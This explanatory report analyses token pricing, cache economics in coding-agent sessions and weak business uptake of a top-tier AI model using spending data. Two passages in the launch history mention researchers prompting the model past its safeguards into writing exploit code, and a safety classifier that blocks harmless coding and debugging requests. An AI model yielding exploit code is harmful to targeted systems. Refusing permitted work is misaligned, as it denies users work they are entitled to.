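# Why the most capable AI models can struggle to win paying users for everyday coding

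## What is a top-tier model, and how do people pay to code with one?

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes more of it. Programmers once used these models mainly to finish a line of code or answer a question. By 2026, many programmers hand over whole tasks, and the model searches the code, edits it and runs the tests. The companies that train these models each sell several, and prices within one company can differ by a factor of eighty. A top-tier model is the most capable and most expensive one that a company sells to the general public. In December 2026, these are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

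Anthropic sells Fable for large, loosely defined engineering problems that can occupy a model for days while it directs hundreds of subordinate agents, according to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Ordinary programming mostly consists of smaller tasks, such as fixing a bug in a form, adding a column to a report, or writing a missing test. For most everyday coding, Anthropic tells customers to start with Claude Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per token. Fable's sales therefore depend on how much work goes beyond everyday coding, and on how many people choose the more expensive model anyway.

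### Tokens and their prices

Sellers measure use in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. Anthropic's *Pricing* equates a 10-kilobyte web page with roughly 2,500 tokens, or about four characters per token. Sellers charge per million tokens, at prices that depend on what the model does with them.

Input is everything the model reads, such as instructions, questions and files. Output is everything it writes, including the reasoning that most current models write out before they answer. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists a single price for "response and reasoning". A cache read is input that the model has already processed and rereads at a large discount. OpenAI explains that the bill is the number of tokens in each category multiplied by that category's rate, added together.

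Output costs the most because a model writes one token at a time, and each token takes a full pass through the network. The model can read a long input largely in parallel, which uses the same chips more efficiently. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all charge five times as much for output as for input on their main models. A cache read costs the least because the seller has kept the results of earlier processing and only has to load them.

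Anthropic also charges to store those results, at 1.25 times the input price for a cache that lasts five minutes and twice the input price for one that lasts an hour. Reading from the cache costs a tenth of the input price on most Anthropic models, a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Fable 5.2. The five-minute cache therefore saves money after one read.

Buyers also influence how much a model writes, because many models have an effort setting that makes them use more or fewer tokens on reasoning. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels, from low to max. The price per token is the same at every level.

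### What happens in a coding session

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug that shows the wrong month on invoices dated 29 February. Claude Code is a harness, a program that gives the model files, tools and instructions. OpenAI's equivalent is Codex. The harness sends the model one long text containing the harness's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the developer's request.

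The model cannot open a file by itself, so it replies with a short structured request for a tool, such as a search for the word "invoice". The harness runs the search on the developer's machine, adds the result to the end of the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back. The model then requests a file, an edit, and a test run in the same way. If a test fails, the harness adds the error message to the conversation and the model tries again. The loop stops when the model treats the task as done and replies without requesting a tool. A model run in such a loop is a coding agent.

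The model rereads so much because it keeps no memory between requests. Each request has to include everything the model needs to know. A file added at the third request is sent again with every later one, so by the fortieth the model has read it 38 times. Each request also includes the tool descriptions. By Anthropic's count, the basic tool instructions plus the descriptions of a command-line tool and a text editor take up 1,585 tokens on Opus 5.5, before the developer types anything.

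In an invented example, the first request of a coding session holds 20,000 tokens. The model writes 500 tokens in reply to each request, and the harness adds 2,000 tokens of file contents and test results each time. After 40 requests the model has written 20,000 tokens, taken in 117,500 tokens of new text, and reread 2.63 million tokens from the cache, which is 95 per cent of all the tokens in the session. At Fable 5.2's prices the session costs about $2.50: $0.53 for cache reads, $1.18 for writing new text into the cache, and $0.80 for output. Without a cache it would cost $22.80.

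So cache reads account for most of the tokens but a much smaller share of the bill. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, puts cache reads at 96 to 99 per cent of "total token expenditure" in coding with agents, and reasons that a 75 per cent cut in Fable's cache-read price in September lowered the cost of using it by 70 to 75 per cent. The 96 to 99 per cent figure is plausible as a share of tokens but too high as a share of dollars. In the invented session above, the same price cut lowers the bill by about 39 per cent.

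Measured bills show the same pattern. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced a chart from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, showing the cost of one benchmark run on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The run cost $2,407, of which cache reads accounted for 11 per cent, cache writes 37 per cent, reasoning 34 per cent and the answers themselves 13 per cent. Reasoning therefore cost more than twice as much as the answers. A benchmark run differs from a working day of programming, and longer sessions increase the share spent on cache reads.

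Pauses can also be expensive. Rereading a 100,000-token conversation from the cache costs two cents on Fable. If the developer goes to lunch and the five-minute cache expires, the next request has to write the whole conversation to the cache again, which costs a dollar. Switching models mid-session has a similar effect, because each model needs its own cache.

### The ladder of models

Anthropic's price list has four levels. Fable 5.2 is at the top, for "demanding reasoning and long-horizon agentic work". Next are Opus 5.5, for long-running coding and office work, and Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most software that companies run on its models. Opus costs half as much as Fable per input and output token, and Sonnet costs half as much as Opus. Haiku 5.5, meant for quick, high-volume jobs such as sorting messages, costs a twentieth of Sonnet's price on prompts of up to 100,000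 tokens. A fifth model, Mythos 5.2, has the same prices as Fable, but Anthropic limits access to it, so it does not count as top-tier here. When Fable's safeguards flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, an older Opus model usually answers instead.

OpenAI's models are tiered in a similar way. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) places Astra at the top for the hardest jobs, Sol in the middle for recurring coding and agent work, and Luna at the bottom for routine extraction and summarising. Google's prices are closer together, and its most expensive general models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, cost the same as Opus.

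Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, cost less than most of these. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, and they compete on price. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and independent hosts both sell access to its V4 Pro. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* lists it at $1.32 for input and $3.96 for output, or half that for work that can wait a day. A host's price can differ from the maker's. In September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed cache reads on V4 Pro at 2.2 cents per million tokens off-peak and 4.4 cents at busy hours, compared with 13 cents at Doubleword. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, makes GLM 5.3 Flash, which a European host sells for $0.20 for input and $0.60 for output, according to LLMBase's *Gemma 4 26B A4B (Reasoning)* page.

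The table gives list prices, the published rates before any discount. Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices come from the companies' own pages in November 2026, with OpenAI's taken from *Flagship models*. Google's prices took effect on 1 December. The two open-weight rows show the prices charged by the companies that host the models, and LLMBase's offer does not include a cache-read rate.

| Model | Seller | Input | Cache read | Output |
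|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Doubleword (host) | $1.32 | $0.13 | $3.96 |
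| GLM 5.3 Flash | LLMBase (host) | $0.20 | – | $0.60 |

*US dollars per million tokens, standard speed.*

Cache reads cost the same on Fable and Opus, so the difference in total cost is smaller in practice than the other two columns suggest. The invented 40-request session costs about $1.50 on Opus and $2.50 on Fable, which is two thirds more rather than double. This assumes that both models take the same number of steps, and they may well not.

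Eight rows are too few to represent the whole market. *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis by The Stochastic Parrot, compared 358 models listed on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many models. The median price of the closed models, whose makers keep the parameters private, was 5.6 times that of the open-weight ones. The margin of error is wide, from 3.75 to 9.05 times, and the comparison doesn't account for quality.

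The payments company Ramp, whose records show what businesses spend on AI, uses a broader "frontier" class that includes Opus and Sol as well as the top-tier models, Fable and Astra. A firm that moves its programmers from Fable to Opus has stopped buying a top-tier model but still counts as a frontier customer in Ramp's figures. The class is not strictly based on price, since Sol now has the same list price as Sonnet, which Ramp does not include.

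### Three ways of paying

The most direct way to pay is by the token, through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. A company connects its harness or its own software to the seller's API and pays for what it uses. The big cloud providers sell the same models on similar terms. Anthropic halves its input and output prices for batches of work that can wait, and doubles them for a fast mode that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly. Customers who pay by the token can calculate the cost of each session and see the price difference between two models on their next bill.

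Many individual programmers instead pay a fixed monthly subscription fee, with limits on usage. Anthropic includes Fable 5.2 in its Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans, which work with both Claude Code and the chat app. An extra session costs nothing until subscribers reach their limit, so they worry less about money and more about running out of usage. Token prices still affect them, though. Woolf notes that the 2026 price cuts carried over to subscription use of Claude Code and Codex.

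The last option is to pay a coding tool or marketplace that buys tokens from several developers and charges the programmer by the month or by use. Woolf points out that programmers can switch models with a toggle in harnesses such as OpenCode and Zed Agent. On OpenRouter, they change the model name in the request. A Claude subscriber needs a second account to try GPT-6.2 Sol, while a programmer on OpenRouter already has access to several hundred models, including open-weight ones.

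### What buyers actually pay

The effective price is the average cost of a million tokens, calculated by dividing total spending by total tokens across all the models in use, including input, cached and output tokens. It can differ greatly from list prices. In the hypothetical session on Fable, the effective price is about $0.90 per million tokens, compared with a list price of $8 for input, because nearly all the tokens are cached tokens, which are billed at a much lower rate.

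Discounts lower the effective price further. Under Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card from the end of August, a promotional price is temporary and leaves the list price unchanged. Google ran a promotion on Gemini 4 Argon until 30 November that returned half of customers' net spending as credits, so the model, listed at $4 and $20, in effect cost $2 and $10. For subscribers, the effective price depends on how much they use. Someone who hits the limit every week pays far less per token than someone who pays the same fee but opens Claude Code twice a month.

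The effective price can also change when list prices don't. It falls when sessions grow longer and the share of cache reads rises, or when buyers shift work to cheaper models. Woolf reproduces figures from Vercel, which passes customers' requests on to many models, in which the average cost per token fell to 43.3 per cent of its April 2026 level while total spending rose. Some of that drop comes from list-price cuts during the year, but the average cannot separate their effect from that of changes in what people bought.

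## What happened when Claude Fable 5 went on sale?

Claude Fable 5, the first model sold under the Fable name, went on sale on 9 June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That was twice the price of Opus 4.8, until then the best model Anthropic sold to everyone. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, with added safeguards for general sale. At launch, Anthropic expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict". Two months later, the first public spending records showed that businesses were buying fairly little of it.

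Anthropic promoted Fable 5 for long, hard jobs. The payments company Stripe, an early tester, reported that the model had converted a 50-million-line codebase in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. The company said that Fable 5's lead over Anthropic's other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex, which implies a small lead on short, simple ones.

### Three days on sale, eighteen days off

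At launch, separate AI systems called classifiers checked each request to Fable and passed it to Opus 4.8 if they flagged it for hacking, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model. By Anthropic's count, this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions. The company also began storing all Fable prompts and answers for 30 days, even for business customers whose contracts had promised no storage. Subscribers could use Fable at no extra cost until 22 June. After that, Anthropic planned to charge them separately until it had enough computing capacity.

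Customers had access to Fable 5 for three days. On the evening of 12 June, the US government issued an export control order barring foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government believed someone had found a way around the safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could do the same.

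The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also reports that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which is the work most programmers would use Fable for.

Fable 5 soon had competitors, including one from Anthropic. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, and thezvi's blog post *Better Call Sol The Workhorse* gives its launch price as $5 for input and $30 for output. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July at $5 and $25.

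### What Ramp's records show

In August, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reported the first figures on business purchases of Fable. Over about a month, Fable 5 made up 6 per cent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 per cent of their spending on its models. GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25 per cent of tokens and 23 per cent of spending at OpenAI.

The Fable figures come from a Ramp product that helps companies manage their token spending and records their use day by day. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, says this sample has a slightly larger share of technology firms than Ramp's usual index, so true adoption is probably even lower. That is a fair guess, since technology firms tend to buy new models first. The records count tokens bought, so they may entirely miss Fable use inside flat-fee subscriptions.

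If Fable accounted for 6 per cent of Anthropic's tokens and 11.4 per cent of the dollars, a Fable token cost 1.9 times Anthropic's average. The other 94 per cent of tokens brought in 88.6 per cent of the dollars, or 0.94 times the average per token, so buyers paid about twice as much for a Fable token as for a token of Anthropic's other models. Fable's list price was also twice that of Opus, but the other models included the cheaper Sonnet and Haiku, which should have pushed the ratio above two. Perhaps Fable sessions were longer and reread more from the cache, which would have lowered the average price per token.

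Effective prices were much lower than list prices. Kharazian gives Fable's price as roughly $10 per million tokens, which is the list price for input alone. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports from Ramp's data that Anthropic's effective price had fallen 22 per cent since 1 August, to 90 cents. That implies an effective price of about $1.15 at the start of August, and somewhere near $2.20 for Fable.

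Sol's 25 per cent of tokens brought in only 23 per cent of the dollars, so by the same arithmetic a Sol token cost about a tenth less than the average token of OpenAI's other models. Sol had a higher list price than the smaller Terra and Luna, so the rest of OpenAI's sales must have included expensive older models, or work with less cached input. An OpenAI customer could move to the flagship without paying more per token than the average for the rest of the range, while an Anthropic customer who moved to Fable paid double.

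Comparing shares exaggerates the gap between the two models, because Ramp's customers spent more on Anthropic than on OpenAI in total. In dollars, Fable took in about 75 per cent as much as Sol in July. But Sol was on general sale for only 23 days that month and Fable for 31, so Fable earned a little over half as much per day as Sol.

Fewer businesses were buying AI for the first time, so the labs' growth had to come from existing customers, above all the heaviest spenders. One would expect those customers to move up to a better and more expensive model, but mostly they had not. Kharazian concluded that Fable had revealed a limit on what businesses would spend, and that the labs would have to build something better than Fable while keeping competitors from getting close.

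One month of sales at one price can't establish an upper bound. It shows only how much businesses bought at $10 and $50 in July, when some of the conditions affecting sales had nothing to do with price. Despite Fable's weak start, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points that month, to 43.5 per cent.

### The share stops growing

In late August the Financial Times reported, also from Ramp's data, that two months after its release Fable made up 11 per cent of what companies spent on Anthropic, and that this share had stalled (summarised in Nusca, 2026, *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point?*).

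Gizmodo's *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models* slightly distorted the report. It described the 11 per cent as a share of Anthropic's revenue from enterprise clients, based on data from 70,000 businesses. The figure measures spending by Ramp's customers, not Anthropic's revenue, and it comes from the token-management product. The 70,000 businesses are the ones behind Ramp's broader index of AI adoption.

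Willison (2026) reproduces a more detailed breakdown for July that shows what businesses bought instead. The table adds the number of days each model was on sale that month.

| Model | Share of July spending | Days on sale in July | Share per day on sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28.0% | 31 | 0.90 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 31 | 0.27 |
| Fable 5 | 8.0% | 31 | 0.26 |
| Opus 4.6 | 6.9% | 31 | 0.22 |
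| Sonnet 5 | 3.6% | 31 | 0.12 |
| Opus 5 | 3.5% | 8 | 0.44 |

*Spending shares from Ramp, as given by Willison; the last column is the share divided by the days.*

The ten models in the full list add up to only 63 per cent, so the total must include other spending. That is why Fable has 8 per cent here and 11.4 per cent elsewhere. The ratios between models still hold. Opus 4.8 took in three and a half times as much as Fable. In its first eight days, Opus 5 took in about 1.7 times as much per day as Fable averaged over the month. A launch week attracts people who only want to try the new model, so that pace may not have lasted, but it suggests that Opus 5 overtook Fable in daily spending almost immediately.

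Fable was still a large product. Willison also cites the Financial Times's figure of $65 billion for Anthropic's annualised revenue in July. If Ramp's 11.4 per cent held across the whole company, Fable would have been earning at a rate of more than $7 billion a year. It disappointed relative to the expectation that a flagship model would draw customers up to a higher price.

### Vercel's records point the other way

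Fable did much better in the same month's figures from Vercel, whose gateway passes requests on to many models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Fable 5 took 13.2 per cent of all spending on the gateway in July, second only to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's models together took 65.1 per cent, so Fable accounted for about a fifth of Anthropic's share, nearly twice the proportion in Ramp's data. Fable also earned more than Sol on Vercel's gateway, but not in Ramp's data.

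Vercel and Ramp have data on different buyers. Vercel's traffic comes from applications already in production, and coding agents are the largest use by tokens, so its customers are mostly software teams with demanding work. Ordinary businesses are much more common in Ramp's sample, though it also leans towards technology. Vercel values every request at list price, which overstates spending on any model that customers buy at a discount.

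Vercel's interpretation is nearly the opposite of Kharazian's. The average Anthropic token on the gateway cost 4.4 times as much as the average token from all other labs, up from 3.4 times in June, partly because of Fable's return. Customers could have switched models by changing one line of code, but most of the spending stayed with Anthropic. Vercel concludes that price competition is happening mainly in the part of the market with the least money.

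Opus 4.8 outsold Fable in both sets of records. Fable's share of the expensive end of the market was respectable in one set and poor in the other, and the difference depends a good deal on whose spending is included.

### Why did businesses buy so little of it?

Any explanation has to account for why Fable's share was already low in July, when Opus 5 had only just come out, and why it didn't grow in August.

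Price is the obvious possible explanation, and the one Kharazian gives. Buyers paid double per token and may have used more tokens. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* that business customers and developers complained about how many tokens Fable used on a task, which emptied their budgets or left them with large bills. Anthropic had claimed at launch that Fable was more token-efficient than its earlier models, citing a coding benchmark. Both can be true, because a vague request to improve a codebase lacks the clear end of a benchmark task.

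Yet businesses were still willing to pay a premium. By Ramp's figures, Anthropic's effective price had been nearly double OpenAI's all year, and Anthropic had more paying business customers. Kharazian told Roytburg in September that businesses are willing to pay high prices but judge them against what else is on the market, where the mid-tier products "are also really good".

Price mattered because the alternatives were good enough. Opus 4.8 was a strong model at half the price, and even Sonnet 4.6, a mid-tier model with a successor already on sale, slightly outsold Fable in July. People who liked Fable tended to keep it for particular jobs. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about the code editor company Cursor, a Cursor developer named Schmidt says you might not need Fable if you have a good idea of how to get from A to B, but it's an excellent choice if you have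 no idea where B is. Most everyday coding is of the first kind. In Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch*, an early tester of GPT-5.6 calls it her team's favourite model to work alongside, but they still give Fable the assignments they want to hand over completely.

Some of the spending on older models was probably just habit, though. Opus 4.6 was two versions out of date by July and still took 6.9 per cent, four times as much as its successor, Opus 4.7. Companies build software around one model, test it, and leave it alone. This lag would hold back any new model, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5 took off within days. Opus 5 cost the same as the model it replaced, so switching needed no new budget.

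The interrupted launch seems to have done less damage than one might expect. Ramp's figures cover the period after Fable's return, so the missing weeks don't directly lower its share. On Vercel's gateway, daily volume returned to almost exactly its level before the ban. Sol had a difficult start too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

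Still, nine in ten of the teams using Fable on the gateway in July had not used it before, and Vercel infers that the customers were different from those in June. Few teams would have used it in a three-day window in June, so this number alone doesn't show how many June teams didn't return. But if they had all come back and used it as much as before, the newcomers would have pushed the volume well above its old level, so some early users must have left or cut back. They may not have wanted to depend on a model that could be withdrawn in an evening, or their first bill may have put them off.

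The data-retention rule made Fable unusable for some companies at any price. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, from Forrester, a research firm that advises large companies, explains that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and allowed no opt-out. The day after the launch, Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was restricting its employees' use of Fable while its lawyers studied the change (Babu, 2026, *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention*). Anthropic admitted in its June statement that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

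The retention rule's reach is hard to measure. Anthropic says in its help pages that the rule affected only organisations that already had zero-retention arrangements, which include some very large buyers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that many enterprises, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention, and that its talks about a solution included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as systemically important. Ramp's sample leans towards technology firms, and Fable's share was low there too, so the rule can't be the main cause. But software companies that handle their clients' code also promise confidentiality, and nobody has published figures on how many stayed away.

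The safety filters are an even weaker explanation. If Opus 4.8 stepped in during fewer than one session in twenty, that can't account for 94 per cent of Anthropic's tokens going to other models. But that rate is an average, and a security team would trigger the filters constantly. It also dates from before Anthropic introduced a stricter classifier in July, for which it published no new rate. Forlini reports complaints about the filters from people doing coding, cybersecurity, biology and AI development. Even rare interruptions can be annoying, because a developer who has paid for the best model to run unattended for hours may find that a weaker one did part of the work.

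The remaining explanation, Opus 5, fits the flat August very well but can't account for the weak July. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the model came within 0.5 per cent of Fable's best score on Cursor's coding benchmark at half the cost per task. On a test of operating a computer, it beat Fable's best result at just over a third of the cost. These are Anthropic's own figures, but Willison (2026) noted on launch day that Opus 5 also led Artificial Analysis's independent ranking, ahead of Fable. Buyers with ordinary coding work then had little reason to pay for Fable.

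Opus 5 also removed most of the other objections to Fable. It had no data retention requirement, and Anthropic expected its cybersecurity filters to step in about 85 per cent less often than Fable's. A company that moved from Fable to Opus 5 in August may have done so for any of these reasons, and its spending record would look the same in each case. Later sales don't separate these reasons either, because the next version of Fable arrived with both a lower price and a way around the retention rule, as Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* recounts.

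## Do usage and spending records show a wider move to cheaper models?

Weak sales of Fable 5 alone don't show that buyers in general were trading down, because many of the businesses that passed it over in July 2026 bought Opus, another frontier model. A wider move would show up in records that cover many models over many months, such as those from Ramp, OpenRouter and Vercel. During 2026, cheap models came to account for most of the tokens at OpenRouter and Vercel, but in all three sets of records most of the money went to other models.

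### Why tokens and money give different answers

Token share is a model's portion of all tokens used, and spend share is its portion of all money spent. Suppose a cheap model costs a twentieth as much per token as an expensive one and handles 75 of every 100 tokens. If a cheap token costs one unit, the cheap model brings in 75 units and the expensive one brings in 25 × 20 = 500, so the cheap model's spend share is 75 out of 575, or 13 per cent. It would need more than 95 per cent of the tokens to reach a 50 per cent spend share.

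If the cheap model has a token share of *t* and the expensive model's tokens cost *r* times as much, the cheap model's share of spending is *t* / (*t* + *r*(1 − *t*)). The two shares can move in opposite directions. For example, if the cheap model grows to 80 per cent of tokens by halving its price, *r* doubles to 40 and its share of spending drops to 9 per cent.

Zhang (2026), in *人类已经不是 AI 最大的用户*, an article on the Chinese technology site ifanr, reports OpenRouter figures for October and November. One DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash 1017, handled 33 per cent of the tokens in requests to write software. Claude Opus 5.5 handled 3.5 per cent but accounted for 27 per cent of the spending. Across the platform, customers paid an average of $0.59 per million tokens for Opus and about $0.02 for the DeepSeek model. If those prices also held for software work, the DeepSeek model accounted for roughly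 9 per cent of the spending.

Neither share measures work done, since a cheap model may use more tokens on the same job. A model's share can also fall while its use grows. If a company keeps its programmers on Opus and starts a customer service chatbot on a cheap model, Opus loses token share even though nobody has stopped using it.

### What Ramp's customers bought

Ramp's token records contain the first sign of a wider shift to cheaper models among businesses. According to Ramp's September index, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, frontier models (then Opus, Fable and Sol) accounted for 45 per cent of tokens, down from a peak of 53 per cent in August. Use grew for cheaper models from the same two labs, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet, and some companies told Ramp that they had set defaults to reduce the use of frontier models. Open-weight models played little part. Only 6.4 per cent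 of AI-buying businesses paid for a routing platform, Ramp's rough measure of open-weight use, and that figure is an overestimate because such platforms also sell closed models.

Eight points in a few weeks is a large fall, but it is measured from an unusual month. Sol and Opus 5 were only weeks old in August, so the peak probably reflects many people trying them out. The September share was still higher than at the start of July.

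*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the frontier class (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) took 69.5 per cent of spending in October, up from 67.7 per cent. Total AI spending rose 1.65 per cent that month. If that growth applies to the same purchases, spending on the frontier class grew by about 4 per cent and spending on everything else fell by about 4 per cent.

The September and November indexes use different measures, but they can be roughly compared. If frontier models had 45 per cent of tokens and 67.7 per cent of spending, a frontier token cost on average about two and a half times as much as any other token. At that ratio, the August peak of 53 per cent of tokens would have meant about 74 per cent of spending. So the late-summer shift probably reduced frontier models' share of spending too, with only a small part of that loss recovered in October.

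Some of the shift may come from the growth of customer support use rather than from programmers changing models. Engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, though their spending was below its summer high. Customer support's share rose from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October. Kharazian expects support work to run mostly on fast, cheap models, so its growth would lower frontier models' share even if every programmer stayed on Opus.

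### A few hundred firms supply most of the money

Kharazian calculates that 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. In October the top 1 per cent of firms spent a median of about $10,200 per employee on AI, the top 10 per cent spent $801, and the median firm spent $16.32. If that 1 per cent is a share of Ramp's customers that pay for AI, it is fewer than 500 firms, mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services.

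A frontier share measured in dollars therefore mainly reflects what those firms buy. The other 99 per cent of businesses supply a fifth of the revenue, so even if they all gave up frontier models, the frontier share of spending would fall by at most 20 points. A figure like 69.5 per cent is weak evidence of what a typical company chooses for everyday coding.

Spending by so few firms is also hard to measure promptly. PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reported Ramp's first estimate for July, which Ramp raised to $7,976 a month later. The September index then showed a 9.7 per cent drop in August, to $7,205. Kharazian named summer holidays and falling prices as possible causes and warned that the figure could change. Ramp (2026) later raised it to $8,568 on its index page, which is above the $7,976 for July. The top firms may still have cut back in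 August if late transactions raised the July figure by a similar amount, but the published numbers no longer show a decline.

### Who is missing from Ramp's records

Ramp's adoption index draws on card payments and bills from more than 85,000 American businesses. It leaves out free tools and work use of personal accounts. Ramp calls the smaller token-management sample "not representative" of its total AI spending, though it finds that the results point in a similar direction.

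The biggest gap for coding is still the one that affected Fable's July figures, use inside flat-fee subscriptions.

Use of open-weight models is also hard to measure from spending records. In the week ending 23 October, OpenAI and Anthropic supplied 97 per cent of the tokens in Ramp's sample, and DeepSeek supplied 0.2 per cent. *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (Kharazian, 2026) puts open-weight models at about 1 per cent of business spending in the December index, excluding companies that run such models on their own machines. Those companies pay no charge per token, so their use appears only in their computing costs.

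Ramp's records give some idea of how much long, unattended work businesses run, the kind of work Anthropic sells Fable for. Agents that worked around the clock would use about 14 per cent of each week's tokens on Sunday. In the third quarter of 2026, Sundays accounted for 6.3 per cent of tokens, down from 9.8 per cent in late 2025 and close to Sunday's 6.5 per cent share of ordinary card transactions. Kharazian concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. Some agents could still be running for eight hours on a weekday, but these data show little sign of jobs that last for days.

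### Do firms buy more expensive models as they gain experience?

The December index contains the best evidence that heavy users prefer expensive models. Kharazian sorted firms by how long ago they first spent $100 on AI in a month. Frontier models accounted for 25.2 per cent of spending after the first month and 64 per cent by month 21. Kharazian uses these figures to rebut the saying "You don't need a Ferrari to go to the grocery store", which people often cite when they attribute falling AI spending to a switch to lightweight models.

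The 64 per cent and 69.5 per cent figures measure different things because the definition of "frontier" changed. In November it meant four named model families, and in December it meant any model that costs more than $15 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Sol belongs to one of the four families but, at its current list price of $10, falls below the December threshold.

The rise could come from individual firms putting a larger share of their spending into frontier models, or from a change in which firms account for most of the spending. In a hypothetical example, 100 firms start out spending the same amount each. Seventy do light office work and put 10 per cent of their spending into frontier models, while 30 are software firms that put in 60 per cent. Frontier models therefore take 25 per cent of the group's spending. Over the next 20 months, the software firms' spending grows twentyfold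 while the others' stays flat. Frontier models now take 55 per cent of the group's spending, although no firm has changed the share it spends on them.

Growth on that scale is ordinary. Kharazian reports that a typical firm's AI spending rises by an average of 23.6 per cent a month in its first year, which compounds to nearly thirteen times the starting amount. The effect of this growth depends largely on how Ramp computed the average, which Kharazian doesn't explain. If every firm counts equally regardless of spending, faster growth among software firms doesn't affect the average. It would then change only if firms left the sample, and it would reach 55 per cent only after all but three of the 70 office firms had left. Office firms that gave up on AI after a few months would move the average towards 55 per cent, but probably not that far.

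Subscriptions could produce a similar rise. If the 25.2 per cent is a share of all AI spending, a new customer that pays only for chat subscriptions has a recorded frontier share near zero, whichever models its employees use. Its frontier purchases appear in the data only when it adds a coding agent and pays by the token.

The effect of newer models is harder to assess. Firms that had reached month 21 by November 2026 first spent $100 no later than about March 2025, about 15 months before Fable existed. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports Vercel data that put a model's half-life at six weeks, and Zhang reports that 84 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in November went to models less than three months old. A firm that always moved to its lab's newest recommended coding model might therefore have ended up in a higher price class without deciding to spend more. But prices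 per token fell during 2026, which would have pushed some models below a fixed $15 line. GPT-5.6 Sol launched at $30 for output, and its successor costs a third of that. If Ramp applied current prices, the month-21 figure may understate how much firms moved up.

Growing demand for strong models is still a reasonable explanation, because engineers who hand whole tasks to an agent have more use for one than someone who asks for an email summary. Ramp could test this by following the same firms over time, or by comparing new and experienced buyers in the same month, when both can choose from the same models.

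### OpenRouter's customers moved to open-weight models

The change is far larger at OpenRouter. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens and 209 billion requests from December 2025 to November 2026. Open-weight models handled 31 per cent of tokens in the first week of that period, 73 per cent in the week of 9 November and 78 per cent two weeks later. Closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending.

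Closed models lost share but handled more tokens because total use grew so fast. Weekly volume rose from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion in a year, while closed models' share fell from 69 per cent to 22 per cent. Their weekly volume therefore rose from 3.7 trillion tokens to 55 trillion, about a fifteenfold increase. Their revenue also grew. Paid spending rose 8.4-fold between early January and late November, and closed models received three quarters of the November total. Even if they had received all the spending in January, their revenue would have grown about sixfold.

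Agents account for much of the gap between token use and spending. OpenRouter classifies each customer key by its behaviour, such as how often it calls tools and how quickly its requests follow one another. Keys that behave like agents rose from 19 per cent of tokens in December 2025 to 79 per cent in November 2026, but they made only 21 per cent of requests and accounted for 54 per cent of spending. The average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, most of them text the model had read before, so token share on OpenRouter partly reflects how much text is reread.

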